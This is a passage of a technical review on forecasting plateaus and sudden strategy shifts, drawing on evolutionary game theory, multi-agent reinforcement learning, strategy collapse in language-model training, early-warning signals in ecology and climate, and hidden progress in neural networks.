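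A new strategy also spreads differently from a disease, which travels faster when some people have distant contacts. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) explains, in a review of earlier work, that distant links tend to slow the adoption of a new strategy because they expose small groups of adopters to outsiders who still use the old one.

Kreindler and Young find that the wait can be short even without local groups, provided the noise is not too weak. Their players follow the logit rule, which applies the softmax formula to payoffs, so they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. The waiting time grows exponentially with the number of players if the noise is below a critical level, but above that level it stays bounded however large the population is. They estimate a wait of roughly 20 to 50 periods for an initial mistake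 rate of about 5%.

In the stag hunt, when everyone else hunts stag, choosing hare by mistake lowers a hunter's payoff by 1. Suppose the logit rule makes hunters do this 5% of the time. Once 5% of a large population hunts hare, stag earns 3.8 on average, 0.8 more than hare, and the probability of the mistake rises to 8.7%. In the following periods, the share of hare hunters grows to 13%, 19%, 33%, 73% and more than 99%. The population leaves stag in seven periods, whereas 200 hunters with a constant mistake rate of 5% would need 5 × 10^20 periods.

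The critical mistake rate in this game is about 2.7%. At 2%, the share of hare hunters rises only to about 3.3% and stays there until a rare accident pushes it further. At 3%, the population still leaves the equilibrium without any accident, but this takes 17 periods, and fewer than 10% hunt hare during the first nine. The result looks like a plateau followed by a jump, but there is no barrier to cross, so someone who knew the rule and the noise level could calculate when the jump would happen.

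A forecaster therefore has to know whether the noise is above or below the critical level before applying any of the escape formulas. This can be hard to tell from early payoffs. In the example, mistake rates of 2% and 3% look almost the same on a plot of the average payoff at the start, but the population with the 2% rate stays on stag almost indefinitely, while the one with the 3% rate leaves within 17 periods. The next section considers whether actual learning algorithms behave like any of these populations.

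### Leaving through a neutral strategy

A population can also avoid the barrier. If another strategy does exactly as well as the current one, selection favors neither, so the other strategy's share can drift at random. This drift may eventually allow a third strategy to succeed where it previously could not. Matthijs van Veelen named this sequence an indirect invasion in 2012.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. If everyone plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move, each player earns 30 per game. A player who always defects earns only 14 against a tit-for-tat player. Players who always defect do better than the rest only if they make up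 more than 94% of the population.

But a player who always cooperates also earns 30, so selection favors neither this strategy nor tit for tat. If a share c of the population always cooperates and the rest plays tit for tat, a defector earns 14 + 36c. This exceeds 30 once c is greater than 4/9, and defection can then spread from a handful of players.

Without selection, the average future share of a strategy equals its present share, so a group of unconditional cooperators that starts at 1% has a 2.25% chance of drifting to 4/9 before it disappears. The population gets another chance each time such a group appears. The drift takes a number of generations roughly proportional to the population size, while the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with population size.

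Julián García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that in repeated games of this kind, no strategy can resist every indirect invasion if another round is likely enough. Populations in these games can therefore keep moving between cooperation and defection. In 2000, Erik van Nimwegen and James Crutchfield had found a similar effect in models of genetic evolution, where populations escaped along neutral paths orders of magnitude faster than they crossed barriers of less fit types. The wait to cross a barrier depended much more on how many mutations it took than on how unfit the intermediate types were.

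Drift makes a shift more likely without changing the score, so the hazard is no longer constant. One could measure this change by letting a defector play against a copy of the population and recording its payoff. The payoff rises from 14 when everyone plays tit for tat to 21.2 when c is 20% and 28.4 when c is 40%. At 20%, the population has a 45% chance of reaching the danger point before the unconditional cooperators disappear, and at 40% the chance is 90%. These probabilities assume that the two cooperative strategies are equally good. If players sometimes defect by accident, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation no longer earn the same, and selection will push c up or down. The test works only if the forecaster already suspects that defection is the strategy to try.

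## Do learning agents follow the laws of evolutionary games?

The laws of escape and equilibrium selection describe populations whose members copy each other or reply to recent play. A reinforcement learning agent does neither, but some learning rules change its action probabilities the same way selection changes the shares of strategies in a population. The evolutionary results apply to those rules with few changes. For other common rules, the plateau lengths they predict can be off by a factor of thousands.

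### Learning rules that match the replicator equation

The comparison treats an agent's probability of choosing an action as the share of a population that uses that action. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence and credits it to Bloembergen and colleagues.

The match is easiest to see in Hedge, a rule that keeps a score for every action and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. After each round, Hedge raises or lowers each action's score by the payoff that action would have earned, multiplied by the learning rate. The log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities therefore changes in proportion to the difference in their payoffs, as it does under the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues note that Hedge and the replicator equation become identical in continuous time. Natural policy gradient also matches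 the equation, because it cancels the extra factor of the action's probability that slows plain policy gradient.

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin found the first link between learning and evolutionary games in 1997, for a simple rule called Cross learning. In 2003, Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived a replicator equation with an added exploration term for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward from each action (the action's Q-value). But Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, point out that the derivation assumes every Q-value changes at every step, whereas an ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it just took. The equation instead describes two modified algorithms, one that takes larger steps for rare actions and one that gathers a large batch of experience before each update.

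### Batch size as population size

Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, worked out what corresponds to population size, mutation and selection strength. The physicist Tobias Galla was one of the team. Their players score each strategy by the payoff it would have earned, averaged over a batch of N rounds, and forget a fraction α of the old score at each update. A parameter β sets how strongly the scores affect the players' choices. With two strategies and a small β, the probability x of playing strategy 1 follows

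dx/dt = x(1 − x)[β(f₁ − f₂) − α log(x/(1 − x))].

The β term is the replicator equation, so β, which acts as a learning rate, corresponds to selection strength. The α term pulls x back towards 1/2 and keeps either strategy from dying out, as mutation does in a population. Exploration has the same effect in Q-learning. Batch size corresponds to population size, because averaging over more rounds makes the scores less noisy.

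The team tested the analogy on the hawk-dove game. A hawk earns 1 against a dove and loses 1/2 against another hawk, while a dove earns 1/2 against another dove and nothing against a hawk. Each player therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. When two agents learn separately, the equilibrium in which both play hawk half the time is unstable, and one agent ends up playing hawk and the other dove. The same equilibrium is stable when an agent plays against its exact copy, because the two cannot take opposite roles.

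The table applies the team's approximate formulas to both cases, with no memory loss and β = 0.1. It shows the average number of updates before noise moves the learners 0.1 away from the even mixture.

| Rounds per batch | Two separate learners (unstable) | One learner against its copy (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 94 | 80 million |
| 20 | 108 | 5 × 10^14 |

The escape time grows with the logarithm of the batch size when the equilibrium is unstable, and roughly exponentially when it is stable. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues confirmed the logarithmic law in simulated learning and checked the exponential law against simulated evolution. In their learning simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the escape time grew almost exactly in proportion to the batch size at the boundary between stable and unstable equilibria, and faster than that at a stable equilibrium.

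In the formula for the stable case, the exponent depends on the batch size divided by the learning rate, so halving the learning rate increases the exponent as much as doubling the batch size. By this measure, a learner with a batch of 10 and a β of 0.1 is about as noisy as a population of 1,600. Large training runs use far bigger batches and smaller learning rates. If they behaved like this game, chance alone would practically never move them out of a stable equilibrium.

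A finite population can lose a strategy through random drift alone, but the team found no learning example of this evolutionary effect. When the average dynamics already led the players to pure strategies, noise only determined which ones.

### Long plateaus in ordinary Q-learning

Goll and colleagues had two Q-learners with no memory of past rounds play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The replicator equation with exploration predicts that both will settle at about 23% cooperation within a few hundred steps. In one run, the learners instead stayed in a lopsided pattern for about 70,000 steps and then began to oscillate. In another, they seemed to have learned to cooperate with each other, but stopped cooperating after about two million steps.

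These plateaus come from outdated estimates. During the 70,000-step plateau, one agent defected almost all the time while its opponent cooperated in about 27% of rounds. Including future rewards, cooperating was worth about 9.1 to the first agent and defecting about 10.4. With accurate estimates, it would have cooperated roughly a fifth of the time. But its estimate for cooperation was far too low, and because it rarely cooperated, it rarely corrected that estimate. The plateau ended once the estimate had slowly risen close to the true value. After that, each agent kept adapting to behaviour that the other had already changed.

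Goll and colleagues built a deterministic model that updates each Q-value in proportion to how often the agent takes that action. It reproduces the plateaus and their approximate lengths, so the shifts do not depend on rare random events. The Q-value of the neglected action rises while behaviour stays the same, so an observer could use it as a progress measure, although the exact timing of the shifts still varies between runs. When the agents started with high Q-values, the long cooperative phase did not appear. When they gave less weight to future rewards, their behaviour settled instead of oscillating.

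### Noise that leads to cooperation

Noise can nevertheless move learners between equilibria, even with large batches. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied agents that remember the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such agents can settle into three stable patterns:

- Always defect.
- Grim trigger: cooperate only if both players cooperated in the last round.
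- Win-stay, lose-shift: cooperate if both made the same choice in the last round, whatever it was.

Only win-stay, lose-shift keeps cooperation going after an occasional mistake. When the researchers removed the noise from learning, at most 40–50% of random starting points led to this strategy, even with the most favourable settings. When agents learned from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, over 80% of 1,000 runs reached it. This took on the order of 100,000 rounds, compared with a million for agents that updated after every round. The shares of the other two patterns first rose and then fell, which suggests that many runs reached one of them and later left it.

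The simple link between batch size and escape time would make such exits very unlikely, but a large batch can contain very little data about rare situations. Each agent explored by choosing at random in 10% of rounds, so two agents that otherwise always defected would both cooperate in only 0.25% of rounds, or about ten times in a batch of 4,096. Each agent would cooperate immediately after such a round only about once every two batches. Its estimate of what mutual cooperation is worth would therefore often be based on a single round.

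Barfuss and Meylahn also tried batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and found no consistent effect of batch size. They suspect that win-stay, lose-shift is harder for noise to dislodge, which would make this a case of stochastic stability. They have no formal theory of the fluctuations.

### Designing rules that select an equilibrium

When the agents are companies' pricing programs, this kind of cooperation is collusion. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that one family of learning rules reliably leads to it. Each player holds a belief about the others' policies, plays a near-best reply and tests the belief against what it observes. A player may still randomly replace a belief that passes the test, but is less likely to do so the more it expects to earn. If a player that expects to earn 1 replaces such a belief 1% of the time, one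 that expects to earn 2 might do so only 0.01% of the time.

The least satisfied player is therefore the most likely to upset the arrangement. As exploration and testing errors become rare, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the worst-off player's value. Here the designer deliberately makes mistakes depend on the situation, a possibility that Bergin and Lipman had raised as an objection.

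Wang and Wu apply the result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough of the market's history and observe it accurately enough, each earns more than the competitive profit in every stochastically stable outcome. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits, although no firm's rule aims at joint profit. A regulator could use this to predict the long-run outcomes of programs that follow such rules, but not when they will occur, because the theorem applies in the limit of very rare exploration, where reaching them can take extremely long.

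*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini et al., 2024) gives a more general method for games with many situations. One part of the algorithm estimates the long-run value of every combination of actions in each situation. The other part treats those values as the payoffs of a simple game and applies a selection rule from game theory, so the combined algorithm favors the same kinds of equilibria as the rule.

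With log-linear learning, for instance, agents select the outcome with the highest potential. The potential is a number that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff when that player switches action. In the original stag hunt, it is 2 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, so the agents would hunt hare. Another rule makes agents with low rewards more likely to become "discontent" and choose at random. This rule selects the outcome with the highest total reward, provided that the players' choices always affect each other's payoffs. These guarantees do not cover standard policy gradient, which is not built around such rules.

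*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) changes the basins of attraction instead, by adding a term to policy gradient that makes each agent account for how its current behaviour will affect what the others learn. In a stag hunt, the share of starting points that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents using methods of this kind cooperated in 32–37% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary policy gradient. Early tests with neural networks gave noisier results. The extra term can also shift the equilibrium itself, so the researchers recommend phasing it out once the agents have entered the desired basin. They measured which basin the agents entered, but a larger basin does not by itself show how long noisy agents would stay there.

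### Strategy collapse in language models

A language model trained on right-or-wrong rewards can have several ways of solving a problem, and these may compete like strategies in a population. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, derive a replicator-like equation for this competition. They start with the coupling between two answers, which measures how much training on one changes the log-probability of the other. They define a strategy as a group of answers with positive and similar couplings. On a set of mathematics problems, answers using the same solution method were much more strongly coupled than answers using different methods.

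Let q be one answer's share of its strategy's total probability. Each update then changes it by

Δq = ηq(f − f̄) + noise,

where η is the learning rate, f is the answer's fitness and f̄ is the average fitness within the strategy. To calculate f, one takes every possible answer to every training problem and adds up the product of its probability, its reward relative to the average and its coupling to the answer in question. An answer can therefore become more likely because of successes on other problems. A correct but specialised method can become less likely because it has little in common with the methods that work elsewhere.

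For three common training methods, the researchers prove that one strategy will very likely take nearly all the probability if accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that high accuracy across varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Together, the theorems predict that accuracy will eventually collapse. The proof assumes a very small learning rate, long answers, and couplings that stay constant during the initial competition.

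In the experiments, models from the Qwen and Phi families improved on competition mathematics and then abruptly got worse under five versions of the training. The researchers found that many solution methods had become hard to elicit by prompting. They also tracked an index of how similar the updates from different answers are, which equals 1 when the answers are unrelated and could reach 16 with the 16 answers per problem used here. They set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level for models before this training. The index passed that threshold early in training, well before it surged and accuracy collapsed. Such an early alarm is little help in predicting when the collapse will come, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate.

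They then prompted the model with four solution methods per problem and added a penalty that kept any one method from growing faster than the others. Together, these changes raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition from 43.3% to 56.7%. With the prompts alone, accuracy stayed at 43.3%, so the balance between strategies seems to matter. The result supports the general account more than the equation, because the main experiments did not compare the predicted shares of strategies with measured ones.

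Concentration on one strategy isn't always harmful. After training, Barzdukas and colleagues' model answered almost only as "Alice", but its accuracy on A questions was still close to the original model's 65%. They used multiple-choice questions, and Huang, Xu and Li say their own theory does not predict a collapse on tests with only a few possible answers.

### Where the analogy fails

A strategy that nobody in a population uses cannot spread, but a neural network can make a strategy more likely without ever trying it, because all its strategies share the same parameters. If training on a common strategy adds 0.01 per update to the log-probability of a related one, the related strategy will rise from one in a million to one in a hundred in about 920 updates. Such coupling shortens the escape from the plateau, and may explain why the model that Sun and colleagues trained on one family of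 puzzles could later master another. Coupling can also be negative and lengthen the escape, as in ray interference, where progress on one skill undoes progress on another. Predicting the effect requires measuring the coupling, which is hard for a strategy that nobody has seen yet.

Training can also create strategies that were not in the initial population, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek. If a new strategy adds a route out of an equilibrium and the existing routes stay the same, the average wait can only get shorter. A forecaster who does not know about the new route will therefore expect too long a wait, as in the earlier example with equilibria X, Y and Z. Nobody knows how often large models develop new strategies during reinforcement learning rather than using existing ones more often.

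The models with a constant mistake rate also misrepresent the noise in learning, which depends on the current policy. Under plain policy gradient without a minimum level of exploration, an agent tries alternatives less often as it becomes more certain, so the noise fades and the escape takes longer. A fixed exploration rate prevents this, and poor estimates of rare actions can then shorten the escape, as they may have done for Barfuss and Meylahn's agents.

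Replicator-like methods learn from sampled actions by dividing the result of each action by its probability, so an action with a probability of 0.1% produces a correction 1,000 times larger when the agent takes it. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this makes the updates noisier than those of policy gradient, where the division by probability cancels out. The extra noise might shorten escapes, but they did not measure escape times.

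Finally, an agent's opponents usually learn too, which can shorten or lengthen the wait. In the hawk-dove game with batches of ten, a separate learning opponent reduces the wait from about 80 million updates to 94 updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, two learning opponents kept up a pattern of cooperation for two million steps, although the replicator equation predicted that they would abandon it within a few hundred.

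## Which transitions give warning, and which cannot?

A learner can abandon a strategy because the strategy has gradually become unstable, or because a rare accident pushes the learner out of it while it is still stable. A gradual loss of stability changes how the learner recovers from small disturbances, and an observer may be able to measure this change before the score moves. When the cause is an accident, there is no such build-up to measure. Most research on this difference comes from ecology and climate science.

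### Critical slowing down

In the stag hunt, suppose nearly everyone hunts hare and the payoff for hunting stag alone slowly rises from 1 towards 3. Under the replicator equation, a small group of stag hunters dies out at a rate of 3 minus that payoff. At a payoff of 1, the group halves in about 0.35 units of time. At 2.9, halving takes 6.9 units, 20 times as long. Mathematicians call this increasingly slow recovery "critical slowing down". The average payoff is close to 3 in both cases, so the score doesn't show that hunting hare is about to become unstable.

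In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) proposed slower recovery from disturbances as a warning sign for systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the brain. In the models they review, recovery typically starts to slow far from the tipping point. An experimenter can measure this with disturbances too small to cause a shift. Where experiments are impossible, the system's response to natural noise should also change.

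Let x be the system's distance from its resting state, k its recovery rate and σ the strength of the noise. Without noise, x is multiplied by e^(−k) in each unit of time. With noise, e^(−k) is the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one measurement and the next. The noise adds σ² to the variance of x per unit of time, while recovery removes 2k times the current variance. These effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2k).

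| Recovery rate k | Time to recover halfway | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation | Independent measurements that 100 successive ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | σ² | 0.61 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5σ² | 0.90 | 10 |

When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. But because successive measurements are more correlated, the same number of them gives a much less reliable estimate of the variance.

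*Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) points out that the variance and the autocorrelation must rise together if the strength of the noise stays constant. Stronger noise would raise only the variance. In a training run, a change in the learning rate can also mislead an observer. Halving the learning rate roughly halves k per update and divides σ² by four, so the autocorrelation rises and the variance falls, although the strategy is as stable as before.

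### Accidents in a stable state

Suppose 20 stag hunters switch to hare because five of them make a mistake in the same period. Just before the switch, the population would still have recovered from four mistakes as quickly as ever, so there was no slowdown to detect. This is a noise-induced transition, a jump out of a state that was still stable.

In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) explain why such a jump leaves little time to react. Apart from constants, the wait for a chance deviation of size L grows as e^(L²/σ²), but the final excursion takes only about log(L/σ). Increasing L from 3σ to 6σ makes the wait about 500 billion times longer and the excursion less than twice as long. Variance and autocorrelation tend to rise during the excursion because the system takes many steps in the same direction, but the same rise also appeared before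 large deviations in a simulated system with only one stable state, where no switch was possible.

Physicists make a similar distinction. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) notes that many abrupt shifts resemble first-order transitions, such as freezing, whereas critical slowing down is characteristic of second-order transitions. Supercooled water, for example, can freeze while its liquid state is still far from unstable.

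The two causes can also combine. As a state loses stability, the barrier around it shrinks, and noise usually pushes the system out before the barrier disappears. If the barrier falls from 20 times the noise to 10 times, the average wait becomes about 22,000 times shorter. An observer could then see that a shift is becoming more likely without knowing when it will happen.

The causes can be hard to tell apart even after the event. Ditlevsen and Johnsen studied the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age that are recorded in Greenland's ice. They found no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation beforehand and concluded that noise had caused the warmings. Ten years later, *Predicting past tipping points* (Lohmann and Ditlevsen, 2020) reported trends in the ice that made the shifts predictable, so noise could not be the only cause.

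*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) directly measured how the climate recovered from volcanic eruptions. Eruptions differ greatly in strength, so Lohmann averaged the response over hundreds of them in eight kinds of ice-core record. The response did not change as the abrupt warmings approached. Before the abrupt coolings that ended the warm periods, some important records showed a larger response and slower recovery. Almost all the records showed the usual statistical warning signs before both kinds of shift, though only weakly before the warmings. The statistical signs and the measured recovery often gave different results for the same record.

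Lohmann had to rely on eruptions, but an engineer can save a copy of an agent, disturb the copy's parameters and watch it recover. In self-play, the engineer would have to copy the opponents too. The type of disturbance also matters, because recovery may slow in only one direction. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a small group of defectors dies out ten times more slowly once unconditional cooperators have drifted to 40% of a tit-for-tat population, but only someone who introduces defectors would notice.

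### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968, the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction that rested on a mathematician's calculation. The calculation gave a randomly chosen person less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. But among millions of people, several innocent ones might match. The prosecution had mistaken the chance that an innocent person matches for the chance that a matching person is innocent.

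In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue that researchers make a similar mistake when they test a warning signal only on systems that collapsed. They simulated a population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions never changed, yet 266 of 1,000 simulated populations died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A researcher who saw only the collapsed populations could wrongly conclude that the signals had detected worsening conditions.

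The populations did collapse, so the warnings could be seen as correct, and the ecologist John Drake suggested that the pattern could even help to forecast purely random collapses. Boettiger and Hastings disagree, because a population above the threshold still tends to recover, and the same pattern accompanies any large deviation. They also tried a stricter method that fits a model of a system approaching a tipping point, and detected no such approach in any of the 266 cases, though they do not claim that the method is immune to the fallacy.

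The remedy is to repeat the experiment and keep every result, including those without a collapse. This is easier with training runs than with ice ages, since an engineer can train many agents with different random seeds. But published examples of abrupt shifts in reinforcement learning are mostly plateaus that ended, so a signal that appears in all of them may be just as common on plateaus that don't end.

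### Warning signals on real data

Early warning signals have mostly performed poorly in tests that include stable systems. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 time series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Most signals did no better than chance. Signals that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, and a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points did poorly. Many of the abrupt changes did not appear to involve a tipping point. Of the 18 records of total plankton, two for each lake, only four met the researchers' criteria for one.

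The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports similar results from a large test by Burthe and colleagues. Variance gave a correct warning in 16 of 170 cases (9%) and a false one in 53%. Autocorrelation gave a correct warning in 19 of 152 cases (13%) and a false one in 47%. By these figures, only about 15% of the variance warnings and 21% of the autocorrelation warnings were right.

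*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) shows that a warning signal can exist in theory but be useless in practice. In its models of honeybee colonies, a gradual rise in the death rate of foraging bees leads to collapse, which critical slowing down should precede. But in simulations, a year of data was never enough to detect the slowing reliably. When the approach to collapse was much longer, detection took about 1,600 days, even though the simulations left out the seasons.

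They then studied five real colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation and five that survived. The table shows how well trends in hive temperature separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Trend in hive temperature | Daily averages | Measurements every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average | 0.57 | 0.66 |

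Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. The most useful sign was a falling hive temperature, though even that result is uncertain because there were only ten colonies.

Controlled experiments have been more successful. Scheffer and colleagues cite slowing down in lasers and nerve cells. In an experiment described in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake, and variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached its shift. In these cases, researchers knew which condition was changing and could change it slowly. This might also be true of a training run if, for example, an engineer gradually makes the task harder, but not if the strategy shifts by accident under constant settings.

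Even a correct warning does not identify which kind of change will follow. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students' mathematics practice, found that nearly 78% of students with early warning signals later had a major change in their grades. Many of the apparent false alarms for dropping out therefore preceded another kind of change. This is encouraging, but a fair test would also need to measure how often grades changed in students without a warning.

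### Forecasting shifts among evolving strategies

The closest work to strategy shifts in training is on simulated populations in which new types keep appearing. In the Tangled Nature model of evolution, each individual has a short string of genes, and its chance of reproducing depends on which other types are present. The interactions between types are random, and offspring can mutate. The population stays much the same for long periods and then abruptly reorganizes, although the rules never change.

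Cairoli, Piovani and Jensen (2014), in *Forecasting transitions in systems with high dimensional stochastic complex dynamics*, forecast these shifts in three steps:

1. They average the population's composition over 100 generations and check that it is stable. (A generation is the average time the population takes to replace itself.)
2. From the model's average behaviour, they calculate which small changes in composition would die out and which would grow. Each change that would grow is an unstable direction.
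3. They track Q, which measures how far the population has moved in an unstable direction. They expect a shift when Q rises.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if half the population always cooperates and the rest plays tit for tat, a defector would earn 32 while everyone else earns 30. Defection is then an unstable direction, but Q stays at zero until the first defectors appear.

The method predicted 85–87% of the transitions. Q typically began to rise noticeably about five generations beforehand, when the population as a whole usually still looked normal. Most of the missed transitions seem to have happened when noise pushed the population in a direction that was only weakly stable. Such directions accounted for about 17% of exits. *Tangled Nature* (2018), a later review of the model, reports that the size of the total population did not help predict transitions.

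*Transitions in systems with High-Dimensional Stochastic Complex Dynamics* (Piovani, Grujić and Jensen, 2015) applied the method to a replicator equation with 256 strategies and random payoffs. In each step, every strategy has a 20% chance of passing 1% of its users to another strategy, and any strategy with a share below 0.1% dies out. In this model, the alarm came tens of steps before the transition and was never false, though it missed more transitions at higher alarm thresholds. In the Tangled Nature model, more than half of the alarms came two to five generations ahead, and some were false. The researchers compared false alarms with the number of transitions, so their figures do not show how often an alarm would go off in a run that never shifts.

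These forecasts rely on knowing how every type affects every other, including types that do not exist yet. When Piovani and colleagues added random errors of up to about 0.2 to interaction strengths between −1 and 1, the method still predicted around 70% of transitions in Tangled Nature, with under 20% false alarms. They also tried a version that needs less information. It detects new types that grow quickly, then checks whether adding them makes the current population unstable. Early results suggested similar accuracy.

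Both versions detect a dangerous newcomer only after it has arrived. They do not predict when it will arrive, and the wait for it may make up most of the plateau. The method in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross, 2014) has the same limitation. It applies to systems near saddle points, such as a population without a certain disease, which can look stable for a long time because nothing has yet pushed them in the direction that leads away. After the push, the distance from the saddle grows exponentially, so an observer can extrapolate its logarithm, much like the log-odds of a rare strategy. Another of the paper's examples is a game on a network, where long periods of near-total cooperation end in outbreaks of defection.

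To use these methods on a neural network, an engineer would have to recognise a new strategy while it is rare and test how well it does against the current ones. A later section discusses attempts to find unstable directions in the network's parameters instead.

### What the length of a plateau reveals

Without such measurements, a forecaster may know only how long the plateau has lasted. The implications of that duration depend on whether the hazard rate is constant, falling or rising.

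A plateau's length does not help predict when a shift will come if the hazard is constant, as in a memoryless escape from a stable equilibrium. But the hazard can rise during a plateau when a barrier is shrinking or when a rare strategy has been growing steadily from a small start. In these cases, the longer the plateau has lasted, the more likely a shift is to come soon.

The hazard falls as a plateau continues if some plateaus have no way out. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that an agent can never leave its plateau, and that otherwise the hazard is 1 in 1,000 per step. An agent that can leave has a 37% chance of still being on the plateau after 1,000 steps, while an agent that can't is certain to be there. If the agent is still there after 1,000 steps, the chance that it can leave is therefore 0.37/(0.37 + 1), or 27%. After 3,000 steps, the chance is 5%.

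The table shows the chance of a shift in the next 1,000 steps for this case, for a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000, and for a hazard that rises steadily from zero and reaches 1 in 1,000 at step 1,000.

| Hazard | At the start | After 1,000 steps without a shift | After 3,000 steps without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Falling, because there may be no way out | 32% | 17% | 3% |
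| Rising | 39% | 78% | 97% |

Three forecasters looking at the same flat curve after 3,000 steps could thus put the chance of a shift at 3%, 63% or 97%. The conclusion that there is no way out also depends heavily on the assumed hazard. If the hazard were 1 in 10,000 instead, the chance that a way out exists would still be 43% after 3,000 steps.

Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. Out of 100 runs with the constant hazard, about 63 would shift in the first 1,000 steps and 23 in the second. With the falling hazard, about 32 and 12 would shift, and with the rising hazard, about 39 and 47. A hazard that falls across many runs may arise because some plateaus were easier to leave from the beginning, or because every agent explored less as it became more certain. Piovani and colleagues found that the length of the quiet periods in their models varied widely because some populations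 were much more stable than others. In such a mixture, the plateaus that have lasted longest tend to be the most stable.

The ends of plateaus may be predictable even if the hazard is constant across many plateaus. Ditlevsen and Johnsen noted that the waits between Dansgaard-Oeschger events fit a constant hazard, and they took this as further evidence that noise had caused the events. Lohmann and Ditlevsen later found trends in the ice that predicted the shifts. These findings are compatible because a hidden process could determine how long each plateau lasts, with lengths that vary as they would under a constant hazard. An observer could then predict a plateau's end by measuring that process, but not from the elapsed time alone.

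## What changes inside a model while its score stays flat?

While a model's score stays flat, a process inside it can determine when the plateau will end. Researchers have measured several such processes in neural networks. Most of these networks learned from examples with correct answers rather than from reward, and their score is the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce.

### Parities and clock arithmetic

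The search for hidden progress began with toy problems. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on sparse parities. The network receives a row of values, each either 1 or −1, and must output the product of a few of them without being told which. If three of 50 values matter, there are 19,600 possible combinations, and a network that uses only two of the right three does no better than chance. Accuracy therefore stays near 50% for most of the run and then rises quickly to 100%.

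In a million trials, Barak and colleagues found no runs that succeeded almost immediately. Some would have if training searched at random for the right combination, because the chance of success would then be the same at every step. When the researchers repeated a run from the same initial weights with different training data, it took about as long as before, so the length of the plateau depended mostly on the initial weights.

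The network makes progress because training pulls slightly harder on the weights of the values that matter. For a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, with 51 values of which two matter, Barak and colleagues' formula gives an average pull of about 0.056 per example on each relevant weight and about 0.001 on each irrelevant one. The pull from a single example varies by about 0.7, which hides the difference at first, but after roughly 160 examples the noise in the average has shrunk to the size of the relevant pull. If four values matter, the pull on each relevant weight is only about 0.001, and the noise takes about 380,000 examples to shrink to that size.

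The team measured this hidden progress by tracking how far the fastest-moving weight was from its starting value. The distance grew while accuracy was flat, and it distinguished real learning from training on random answers.

They also proved that a simplified network has a plateau even without noise. In this network, each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the others. With three relevant values, each hidden among 100 candidates, a relevant weight w that starts at 1 follows dw/dt = w². Accuracy reaches 51% when w has grown to only about 3.5, but this takes almost three quarters of the time needed to reach 99%.

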